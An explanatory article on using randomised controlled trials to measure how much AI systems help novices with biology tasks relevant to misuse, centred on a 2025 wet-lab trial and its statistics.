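# Randomised controlled trials as evidence for AI safety policy, and what stands in the way of running them

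## What a randomised trial adds to the evidence on AI safety

A randomised controlled trial assigns participants by chance to receive something or go without it, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the thing received. The groups are called arms, and the group that goes without is the control arm. The method developed in agriculture and medicine, and economists adopted it widely much later. In AI safety, the thing received is usually access to an AI system, and the outcome is how well participants then perform a task relevant to some risk.

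Governments already rely on tests of AI systems. The EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, New York and California have passed laws that require developers to report safety evaluations publicly, and the large developers have tied voluntary commitments to test results. But most of the tests compare one AI system with another. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that these tests often don't adequately measure how a system affects its users.

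A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers give to a model alone and score. In 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, using troubleshooting questions from the experts' own specialties. Nobody knew whether this meant that any subscriber now had a better adviser than most virologists would make, or whether people without training could now manage laboratory work that had been beyond them. Both the model and the experts had only answered written questions. The few published studies that had put people in a laboratory with an AI system had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

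The missing quantity is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. A human uplift study measures this with a trial or a close substitute. Paskov and colleagues concede that the name is a misnomer, because some of these studies find no improvement.

### Two possible outcomes, one of them observed

A novice (a participant with little or no training in the field) attempting a laboratory task has two possible outcomes: the result she would get with AI, written Y(1), and the result she would get without it, Y(0). The effect of AI on her is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because she can attempt the task for the first time only once, either with AI or without it. If she does it with AI first, repeating it without AI would not reveal Y(0), because she would already have had practice.

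*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, credits this notation to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1923 also worked out a way round the problem. Give up on the individual and aim at the average effect over all N people in the study:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\bigr)$$

Half of the values in this formula are still missing. Neyman's estimate of it uses only the half that a researcher can see. Assign people to the two arms by chance, then subtract the average outcome in the control arm from the average outcome in the AI arm:

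$$\hat{\tau} = \overline{Y}_{\text{AI}} - \overline{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

In *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, Athey and Imbens (2016) imagine ten people, five of whom receive a treatment. The table gives invented numbers for such a case, where 1 means the person completes the task and 0 means they fail. A real researcher would see only the last two columns.

| Novice | With AI, Y(1) | Without AI, Y(0) | Effect | Arm drawn | Observed |
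|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | AI | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | control | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | AI | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | AI | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | control | 0 |
| F | 0 | 1 | −1 | control | 1 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | AI | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | AI | 0 |
| I | 0 | 0 | 0 | control | 0 |
| J | 0 | 0 | 0 | control | 0 |

Five of the ten people would succeed with AI and three would succeed without it, so the true average effect is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. In this draw, three of the five people in the AI arm succeed and two of the five in the control arm do, so the estimate is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which equals the true effect.

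That is luck, because only 80 of the 252 ways to draw five people out of ten give 0.2. In 56 draws the arms show no difference, and in 30 the AI appears to do harm. The estimates range from −0.4 to 0.8, but their average over all 252 draws is exactly 0.2, because each person is in the AI arm in half of the draws and so neither arm systematically gets the most or least able people. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

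An unbiased estimate can still be far from the true effect in any one trial. With ten people, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.25, which is larger than the effect itself. With a thousand people in the same proportions, it falls to about 0.02. The main practical difference between chance error and the errors that arise when people sort themselves into groups is that a larger sample reduces only chance error.

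The calculation also assumes that each person's outcome depends only on her own assignment. If C, who has AI, coaches her friend E, who does not, then E's outcome depends on C's assignment too. Without the assumption, each of the ten people has 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible outcomes instead of two, one for every way of assigning AI across the group.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity* (2021) that a randomised trial establishes less than the phrase "gold standard" suggests, because it estimates the average effect in the people studied, while the claims that matter for policy are nearly always about other people or about a single case. A positive average proves that AI helped at least one person in the study, but it does not identify whom. In the table, it also hides the fact that the AI misleads F.

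Athey and Imbens take a more favourable view of trials but agree that a result may not hold for other people, partly because participants have to consent and those who consent may not resemble those who refuse. This is a serious problem in research on misuse, since the person of most concern is unlikely to volunteer. They reply that a non-randomised study of the same people would have the same problem and selection bias as well. That seems right, and it is a reason to prefer a randomised comparison where one is possible, though not a reason to settle a question on one trial.

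### Benchmarks, red-teaming, surveys and usage data

A large advantage of benchmarks is that a developer can put the same questions to each new model as soon as it exists. They show what a model can produce when someone asks the right question in the right form. A poor score is fairly good evidence that the model would make a poor adviser, but a high score is harder to interpret. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, list what biology benchmarks leave out: manual skill, whether a novice can get an expert answer from the model at all, and whether she can apply it over a long and complicated job.

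These omissions mattered. In the trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025, 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of novices answering biology questions and writing code at a computer, found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

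Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice, so the participants' clumsiness was not the only cause of the laboratory result. They also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Reading transcripts is not a rigorous method in Cartwright's sense, but it is the sort of evidence she wants beside a trial, because it bears on the steps between the cause and the effect. Here it changes what one should expect if the trial is repeated with newer models.

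Benchmark designers have been moving closer to laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI published BioBasicsBench, which it describes in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*: 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent has to interpret raw experimental data. This repairs part of the problem, since real data are messier than exam questions. There is still no human user in the test, so it cannot measure uplift. (If the worry is about an AI agent that works without a person, a test of the agent alone is the more direct one.)

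In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave or reveal something dangerous. One success proves that the failure is possible, with less effort than it would take to show this by averaging over ordinary users. But red-teaming usually has no control arm, so a tester who extracts a worrying answer does not know whether a search engine would have served as well. Paskov and colleagues argue more generally that these exercises lack the structure needed to estimate cause and effect reliably.

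Surveys are an unreliable measure of uplift, though they record what people believe about AI, which can be worth knowing for its own sake. Hong and colleagues asked both arms how useful AI was in week 2 and again in week 8. The participants without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI grew less convinced that it was helping. A survey of one group alone would therefore have shown a clear trend, but the opposite of the trend in the other group.

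Usage data come from real life, in quantities that no trial can match, but people decide for themselves whether to use a tool. In the table, only A, B and F can manage the task unaided. If they are also the keenest on new tools, and G and H join them as users, two of the five users succeed and none of the five non-users does. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 0.4, twice the true effect, and a larger sample of the same kind would give 0.4 again with more confidence.

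A study of schoolchildren shows how hard observational data are to interpret. Three economists tracked 27,000 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, about 80% of whom reported using AI. After six months, the users' homework scores had risen by 18%, but they scored 20% below non-users in exams, according to Hindustan Times' *Does AI stop children from learning?* The drop was concentrated among pupils who rushed their homework. AI may have made them rush, or pupils who were already losing interest may have used AI to finish quickly and would have done badly without it. The same article describes an experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without a chatbot, and those with it did better, even a week later. The ages and tasks differ too much for one result to refute the other, but only an experiment that controls who gets the chatbot can rule out lost interest as the cause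 of both the AI use and the poor scores.

How much people use a tool is no better a guide. In the AI arm of the laboratory trial, the amount of text participants exchanged with the models did not predict their success at growing cells, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a link.

### Testing a claim and testing a measure

Policymakers can use a trial for two purposes, and the design depends on the purpose. One is to test a claim about what an AI system does, such as that it lets novices complete laboratory work they otherwise could not. The other is to test whether a policy measure, such as a safeguard, a training course or a rule about how people may use the system, works.

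The laboratory trial is an example of the first use. Hong and colleagues wanted to know what the models could do for a novice, so they gave participants models with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The trial therefore did not test whether the classifiers work. Testing that would require giving one arm the filtered model and another the unfiltered one.

Schools offer the clearest examples of the second use, and of how easily it is confused with the first. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* describes a 2024 trial in 58 schools run by the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds research on teaching. One group of science teachers prepared lessons with ChatGPT and a written guide to using it, while the other was asked to use no generative AI. The main outcome was teachers' workload. A head teacher can learn from this design whether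 to adopt the package, but a ministry deciding whether to pay for guides would learn little, because the design cannot separate the guide's effect from the chatbot's.

Adding a third arm solves this. *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces a trial that the foundation has planned for 2027 in up to 63 schools. Pupils aged about 15 will revise science with a chatbot in its standard mode, with one in a guided mode meant to make them think, or without AI. One to two weeks later they will sit a test unaided. Comparing the standard mode with no AI tests the claim that chatbots affect learning, and comparing the two modes tests the measure, which here is the guided mode. The drawback is that the same number of pupils is split across three arms, so each comparison is less precise.

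The distinction matters for safety policy because answering one question does not answer the other. For example, a trial might show that a model gives novices substantial uplift without showing which safeguard would remove it.

### How few safety trials there are

The best account of the field comes from RAND, an American non-profit research institute, where Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had run or were running human uplift studies. They began with a literature search covering January 2023 to June 2025, which returned 106 articles. Ten of these compared people's performance at a task with and without a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The ten studies covered subjects such as legal work, teaching and debating, but not misuse. The researchers then added potential interviewees from AI developers and their own contacts, and asked each interviewee to suggest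 more.

In all they approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025, mostly for about an hour. The conversations covered 16 separate studies:

- Fifteen were randomised controlled trials with at least one arm that had access to a language model and one that did not.
- The number of participants ran from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only three studies had more than 1,000.
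- Six concerned biology or biological risk, and seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse by an attacker.
- Nine had been published and four were under review. The experts did not expect the other three ever to appear, for commercial or security reasons.

The search may have missed some trials because its terms were narrow. A looser search for trials and language models returned close to 4,000 hits, too many to sift. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated attempts to reach more, so unpublished company studies are probably under-counted. However, later interviewees kept suggesting people who were already on the list, as one would expect if the field is small. Interviewees also described many problems with running such trials, including the choice of control arm and models that change halfway through.

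Economists are running many trials of AI. *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), a note from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, counts entries in two registries where economists record their trials in advance. Of the 10,214 trials registered between 2019 and mid-2026, 739 involved AI. AI's share of new registrations rose from one in thirty to nearly one in five in less than four years. Total registrations also grew, from just under 1,000 in 2019 to around 1,650 in 2024, so a shrinking total does not explain the rise.

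CGD's count of 739 AI trials should be discounted somewhat because CGD classified trials by keyword, and words like "chatbot" and "machine learning" catch studies in which AI merely delivers farming advice or sorts images. The two registries also may not include biosecurity trials, so the 739 trials and RAND's seven misuse studies shouldn't be treated as parts of one total. Still, behaviour, education and labour account for more than half of the AI trials.

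Anthropic has committed $200 million, through a fund for economic research, to large trials of pilots and programmes, not all of which will involve AI. So the shortage of trials in safety research does not come from a general lack of people who know how to run them or funders willing to pay for them. Paskov and colleagues think uplift research has drawn far too little on fields with long experience of trials, and only half of the 16 studies they discussed had a social scientist on the team.

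## How a trial is run, step by step: the 2025 wet-lab study

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues follows the pattern of a medical trial closely enough to be a worked example. Active Site, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do in synthetic biology, held the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in a wet lab (a room where people handle cells and liquids rather than data). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes it as the largest and longest in-person trial on AI and biology. The trial's main weakness is that too few participants succeeded for a sample of its size, which a reader can check with simple arithmetic.

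### From a threat model to an outcome

A threat model specifies who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. In this trial, it is a novice with AI and the internet but no human teacher, who tries to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial does not directly address other threat models, such as a team of experts who use AI to design something new, as Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, points out in a 2026 post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

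It would have been unethical to ask 153 people to make a dangerous virus, so the researchers chose five tasks that use similar skills on low-risk materials: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. They used unrelated materials for each task so that a participant who finished all five would not have made anything dangerous.

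The three tasks in the middle of that list are the core tasks, because someone who fails any one of them cannot make a virus. The primary outcome, the result researchers name in advance as the main test of their hypothesis, was whether a participant completed all three. This matches the threat model, but few people pass three hard tasks in a row, so the trial needs more participants to detect a difference between groups.

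### Recruiting, training and assigning 153 novices

The team advertised at universities around Boston, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. It accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. It aimed for 160 people and enrolled 153.

About 81% of the participants were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject. On a survey of laboratory experience scored from 0 to 30, 84% scored 10 or less. At the end of the trial, 127 of them took a test of non-verbal reasoning. Their average score was about 115, on a scale where the general average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. In this trial, "novice" therefore mostly means a bright student who has not worked at a laboratory bench.

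Before being assigned to an arm, all participants took a four-hour course on using language models. It covered writing good prompts, using images and documents, and dealing with false answers, with examples unrelated to the study tasks. Because both arms took the course, any general benefit from it cancels out in the comparison. The course also weakens the objection that the novices failed because they had never learned to use a chatbot, but does not remove it, because 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image during the trial, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment.

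An independent statistician used a computer program to assign participants at random. The program took its starting numbers from a public source of random numbers run by the US standards agency, NIST, at times the team had registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result. The statistician ran the draw separately for the morning and afternoon groups because the two arms worked in separate spaces and each session needed enough benches. The separate spaces presumably also made it harder for a participant with AI to coach one without it. The draw put 77 people in the AI arm and 76 in the control arm.

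In the AI arm, 12 people held a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control arm. The researchers compared the arms on dozens of characteristics, so one gap of this size is unsurprising. If it had any effect, it probably favoured the AI arm.

### What each arm could use

Participants in the control arm could use search engines, video sites, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post on them. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every known AI tool, including AI summaries in search results. Participants in both arms could not use email or messaging, because help from someone with biology training would also have spoiled the comparison.

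In an exit survey, 65 people in the control arm said they had never used AI during the study, four admitted to using it, and seven gave no answer. Hong and colleagues repeated their analyses without the four and reached the same conclusions. The true number may be higher, because admitting to AI use meant admitting to breaking the rules.

Participants in the AI arm could use everything on the control arm's list, plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They could switch between models or use several at once. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, though individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). They made fewer internet searches than the control arm, but participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

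The set of models also changed during the trial. The team added GPT-5 on 7 August, with 12 of the 39 sessions left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, with five left. The trial therefore estimated the effect of access to a changing collection of mid-2025 models, not to a snapshot (a version that stays fixed throughout a study). Participants spent most of their time with the older models.

### Thirty-nine sessions

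Participants worked in four-hour sessions, five days a week, for eight weeks, or 156 hours in total. The team told them what to achieve but gave them no protocols and, beyond safety training, no instruction in using the equipment. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

The trial did not go entirely to plan. Few people passed the liquid-measuring task at first, so on the second day the team introduced an easier standard for moving on. Anyone who had not met it by day 10 could move on anyway. The RNA task did not open until session 23, for logistical reasons.

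Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 sessions, and the other 25 left early or missed too many. Dropping such people from the analysis can make the two arms less comparable, which random assignment is meant to prevent. For example, if AI kept struggling participants from quitting, the people remaining in the AI arm would be less able on average than those remaining in the control arm. The main analysis therefore kept all 153 people in their assigned arms, an approach called intention-to-treat. The team also planned a supporting analysis of only the regular attenders, 64 in each arm, which is called a per-protocol analysis.

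### Blinding and pre-registration

Blinding means keeping people who could influence a result from knowing who is in which arm. In a drug trial, researchers can blind patients by giving some of them a dummy pill. Participants would notice if they were given a dummy chatbot for eight weeks, so Hong and colleagues blinded the people who judged the work.

Each participant had a random code for labelling samples and a pseudonym, such as "Wise Wolf", for daily use. Two couriers who knew the assignments collected the samples, but they took no part in designing the study, assessing the outcomes or analysing the data. The team mixed samples from both arms before testing them, so scientists could not favour one arm, whatever result they hoped for. The statisticians wrote their analysis code before they learned which arm was which.

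Participants' knowledge of which arm they are in can still affect the result. Those in the control arm might become discouraged, or might work harder to prove a point. The team asked both arms about effort and frustration throughout the eight weeks and found similar levels, which is somewhat reassuring.

Researchers who see their data before choosing an analysis can try several outcomes and statistical tests, then report the combination that gives the most striking answer. To prevent this, they pre-register the trial by publishing or depositing their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began. They registered a more detailed statistical plan after the trial had started but before unblinding, when the analysts learn who was in which arm. A plan completed at that stage gives weaker protection because the researchers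 may already know how many people are succeeding overall, although they still cannot know which choice would favour the AI arm.

The team made two late changes, both before unblinding, and the paper discloses them. It replaced the planned statistical test, which works poorly when successes are rare, with one suited to small numbers. After the sessions had ended, it also cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, on the grounds that participants had received too little material to reach the original standard. This second change directly affected the primary outcome. If the team had known which arm's samples fell between the old and new standards, it could have chosen which arm came out ahead.

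### What the planned analyses found

On the primary outcome, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is the success rate in one arm divided by the success rate in the other. (The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad.) Here the ratio is 5.2 / 6.6, or 0.79, so people with AI succeeded about four-fifths as often as people without it.

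With only nine successes, chance could easily have divided them differently between the arms. Two more in the AI arm would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. The team used Fisher's exact test, which assumes that AI made no difference, so the same nine people would have succeeded in either arm. If all 153 people were assigned to the two arms at random, the AI arm would get at least four of those nine in 75.9% of the possible assignments. This is the P value of 0.759. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant only if the P value is below 0.05.

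A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated trials. For the primary outcome it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The table gives the main result and the separate tasks.

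| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

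Every interval includes 1, the value at which AI makes no difference. The result for growing cells came closest to statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended regularly, the gap was a little wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). In another planned analysis, which the researchers labelled exploratory, the AI arm succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

AI probably helped people grow cells, but this is not established, for two reasons. The per-protocol figure depends on who stayed in the trial, which random assignment did not control. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks without tightening the significance threshold for each, because they considered each task a distinct skill. If AI had no effect on any of the four and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant is about 19%.

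The team had also planned an easier milestone for each task, to record partial success. The AI arm did better on three of the four milestones beyond liquid-measuring, though none of the differences was significant. The fourth was for the virus task, and 13% of each arm reached it. More people in the AI arm succeeded at that task than reached its milestone, which suggests that the milestone no longer marked partial success once the team had lowered the standard for success.

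### Why 153 people were too few

Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Before a trial, planners decide how much power they want, guess the success rate in each arm, and work out how many people they need.

Write *p*<sub>C</sub> for the guessed rate in the control arm, *p*<sub>A</sub> for the guessed rate in the AI arm, and *n* for the number of people per arm. The standard error, meaning the standard deviation of the observed gap between the arms, is then:

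$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_C(1-p_C) + p_A(1-p_A)}{n}}$$

Hong and colleagues planned a one-sided test at the 5% level. Such a test looks only for a benefit from AI, and it gives a significant result when the observed gap is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the true gap were exactly that large, about half of all trials would fall short of the threshold. To get over it 90% of the time, the true gap has to be another 1.282 standard errors higher. Setting *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>C</sub> equal to 1.645 + 1.282 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the sample-size formula:

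$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \,\bigl[p_C(1-p_C) + p_A(1-p_A)\bigr]}{(p_A - p_C)^2}$$

From pilot simulations the team expected 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. Putting in these rates gives

$$n = \frac{8.57 \times (0.153 + 0.241)}{0.216^2} \approx 72$$

people per arm. A common variant of the formula, which calculates the standard error slightly differently for the case where AI has no effect, gives 75, the number in the paper. A two-sided test, which would also look for harm, would have needed about 89.

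With 76 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial was large enough to detect the effect its planners expected. But their guesses were badly wrong for two of the three core tasks.

| Task | Control arm, expected | Control arm, observed | AI arm, expected | AI arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
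| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Errors like these compound because the chance of completing all three tasks depends on the product of the chances for each. Hong and colleagues write that success with the cells was also much higher than anticipated, but their own calculation used 53%, which was nearly right for the control arm. The specialists and practised forecasters in a companion study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, were also too optimistic. Even their lower guesses of 12% and 27% would have required about 115 people per arm.

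A low success rate in the control arm makes a given relative improvement harder to see. Consider an AI that doubles a novice's odds of success, where odds are successes divided by failures. In the control arm there were five successes and 71 failures, so the odds were 5/71, or 0.070. Doubling them gives 0.141, which corresponds to a success rate of 12.3%. The odds ratio is 2, but the gap is less than six percentage points. With these rates, the formula gives

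$$n = \frac{8.57 \times (0.061 + 0.108)}{0.0577^2} \approx 440$$

people per arm, which is nearly six times as many as the trial had.

The trial had little chance of detecting an AI that doubled the odds of success. With about 76 people per arm, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points, so a significant result requires an observed gap of 7.7 points (1.645 standard errors). The true gap would be only 5.8 points, so most trials of this size would miss it. The formula gives a power of about 34%, and Hong and colleagues calculated about 36% after the trial. These estimates may be too high, because Fisher's exact test is strict when successes are rare. With five successes in the control arm, the test would have required 13 in the AI arm, while an AI that doubled the odds would produce nine or ten on average.

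The same doubling of the odds would be much easier to detect in a task that about half of people can do. In the control arm, 55.3% succeeded with the cells. Doubling the odds would raise this to 71%, and about 153 people per arm would be enough to detect the change. That is twice as many as the trial had, but a third of the number that the primary outcome required.

The null result is still informative. The 95% interval for the primary outcome runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. The planners had expected an improvement of 21.6 points, so the trial gives good evidence against an effect as large as the one it was designed to detect. It cannot rule out that AI doubles a small chance of success. Whether such an effect would matter depends on how many people might try.

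The control arm also gives an estimate of how much a novice can do unaided, at least for students with a stocked laboratory and eight weeks to work in it. Righetti writes in the post for METR that people had previously disagreed about how much that was.

### Pooling the tasks and counting the steps

The primary outcome ignores most of what happened in the laboratory. Someone who completes two core tasks and narrowly fails at the third counts the same as someone who never starts. After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. In outline it looks like this:

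$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j + b_j T_i + u_i$$

Here *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the chance that participant *i* completes task *j*, and *T*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for someone in the AI arm and 0 for someone in the control arm. The term *a*<sub>j</sub> reflects how easy the task is, *u*<sub>i</sub> reflects the participant's general skill, and *b*<sub>j</sub> is the effect of AI on that task. The model assumes that the five effects are somewhat similar and estimates how similar from the data. The estimate for a task with few successes therefore also uses data from the other tasks, which statisticians call partial pooling.

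For the three core tasks together, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a hypothetical further task of the same general kind, it gives 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62), which is the "approximate 1.4-fold increase" in the paper's abstract. The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one for the primary outcome by coincidence. Unlike a confidence interval, each of these Bayesian credible intervals has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model and its starting assumptions are right. On the same assumptions, the probability that AI helps at all is 78% for the core tasks and 86% for the hypothetical one.

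The observed ratio of 0.79 for the core tasks depends on nine people. The model's estimate is above 1 because it also uses data from everyone who completed one or two of the tasks, and the AI arm did better on four of the five.

Pooling results across tasks is a sensible response to sparse data, and the four versions of the model that the team tried broadly agreed on the pooled estimate, though less so on individual tasks. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and five tasks provide little evidence about a typical one. Hong and colleagues conclude that average uplift was probably modest and that the model excludes effects above 2.6 times. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is too strong because the 2.6 figure depends on the assumption that the tasks resemble one another. A very large average effect does still look unlikely.

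In another exploratory analysis, the team divided the four tasks after liquid-measuring into 22 steps, starting with whether a participant had begun the task. At 21 of the 22 steps, the share of participants who completed the step was higher in the AI arm. The exception was the final step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with the AI arm ahead on 16.) The team also used a model to estimate, for each task, the odds of getting further with AI than without it. The probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks.

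The 21-out-of-22 result is less decisive than it sounds because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead tends to carry through to later steps. Some of the early steps record only that a person started a task or ordered materials. Getting started does matter, since nobody can finish without it, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further in eight weeks might succeed with more time. That is plausible, but nobody followed the participants after the last session.

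Measures of intermediate progress also depend on how researchers code each step. For DNA assembly, 60 people in the AI arm ordered materials, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having ordered the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had ordered several options, only some of which were correct. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and four more used the right combination with a wrong method. The other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

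The recoding attributes much of the failure to planning rather than hands-on work. Of the people coded as having the right materials, 12 of 56 (21%) succeeded under the original coding and 12 of 29 (41%) under the new one. These counts cover only the AI arm, so they do not change the estimate of uplift. Re-estimating it would require recoding the control arm in the same way. The counts do show that a step can be recorded as complete when the participant has not solved it.

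### Limits of the design

Hong and colleagues list several ways in which the trial differs from the threat model. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, and the team had simplified some tasks, so success was easier than it would be for someone working alone in secret. But participants also had only eight weeks, could not study at home, and used ordinary chat products rather than specialised tools built on top of the models, restrictions that a determined person would not face. Righetti accepts that nobody yet knows whether trials like this one overstate or understate what AI does in the real world.

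The individual results are harder to interpret because participants had to succeed with the cells before attempting to produce a virus. In the AI arm, 53 people succeeded with the cells, and 14 of them went on to produce the virus. In the control arm, 42 succeeded with the cells, and nine of them produced the virus. Among those who could attempt the virus task, the success rates were therefore 26% and 21%, a ratio of 1.23 rather than the 1.54 in the table of results. Much of the apparent benefit of AI in virus production may have come from its help with the cells. Even the smaller ratio may be biased, because the people who got that far were not a random selection from each arm.

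Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. An average over 77 novices could hide a few people for whom AI made a great difference. The team tested whether the effect on cell growing varied with reasoning ability, laboratory experience or previous use of language models, and found no clear pattern. But each subgroup had so few participants that the tests would have detected only a very large variation.

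The trial's findings are also limited to the models it tested. No wet-lab trial with models released in 2026 appears to have been published by November of that year, though a developer or a government could have run one privately. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still cites the 2025 trial as its evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is more recent, but it uses the same participants' records. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, with the 2025 results as the baseline.

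## What other trials have found, and why their results differ

The wet-lab trial found no clear effect on its main outcome, but other trials have reported anything from no difference to a fourfold improvement. The findings differ partly because the trials made different comparisons and expressed their results differently, so the designs need as much attention as the main figures.

### Early trials of biological misuse

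The first trials asked people to make plans on paper, and most found little benefit from language models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In a study published in 2024, RAND researchers randomly assigned 15 red-team cells, small groups playing the part of attackers, to plan with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. The plans made with and without a model did not differ significantly in viability (P = 0.64). OpenAI tested 50 experts and 50 students with either the web alone or the web and GPT-4. It found at most a mild improvement, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. Anthropic's 2024 trial of 30 experts also found no significant uplift.

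In 2025 Anthropic reported a larger effect, with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The trial had eight to ten people per condition, so one or two strong participants could change the ratios substantially, and Gupta and colleagues list only descriptive statistics for it. The result still contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Opus 4 under a stricter safety level, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

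### Novices answering biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift* reports a larger study by Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Its 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Those without AI could search the internet.

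Only part of the study was randomised. Forty-seven participants had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI, usually on a single coding task. The other ten, who had mostly studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, supplied the answers for six of the eight task sets. They alternated between working with and without AI on successive tasks, in a fixed order. Alternation removes differences in ability between the arms, because each person appears in both. But people who know which condition comes next can choose an easier or harder question to suit it. The researchers limited this by sending participants to whichever set had the fewest completed answers.

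The paper's headline claim is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is almost certainly an odds ratio, because the paper labels the interval around it (2.63 to 6.87) that way. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4.

Participants with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. They averaged 28% against 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 78% against 17% on a coding task about gene fragments. The exception was a long virology task, on which those with AI scored 53% and those without scored 58%. Everyone doing that task had received the published paper describing the central method, so AI had less to add.

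The study also found that novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four sets that had expert scores. This comparison favours the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on the multiple-choice sets.

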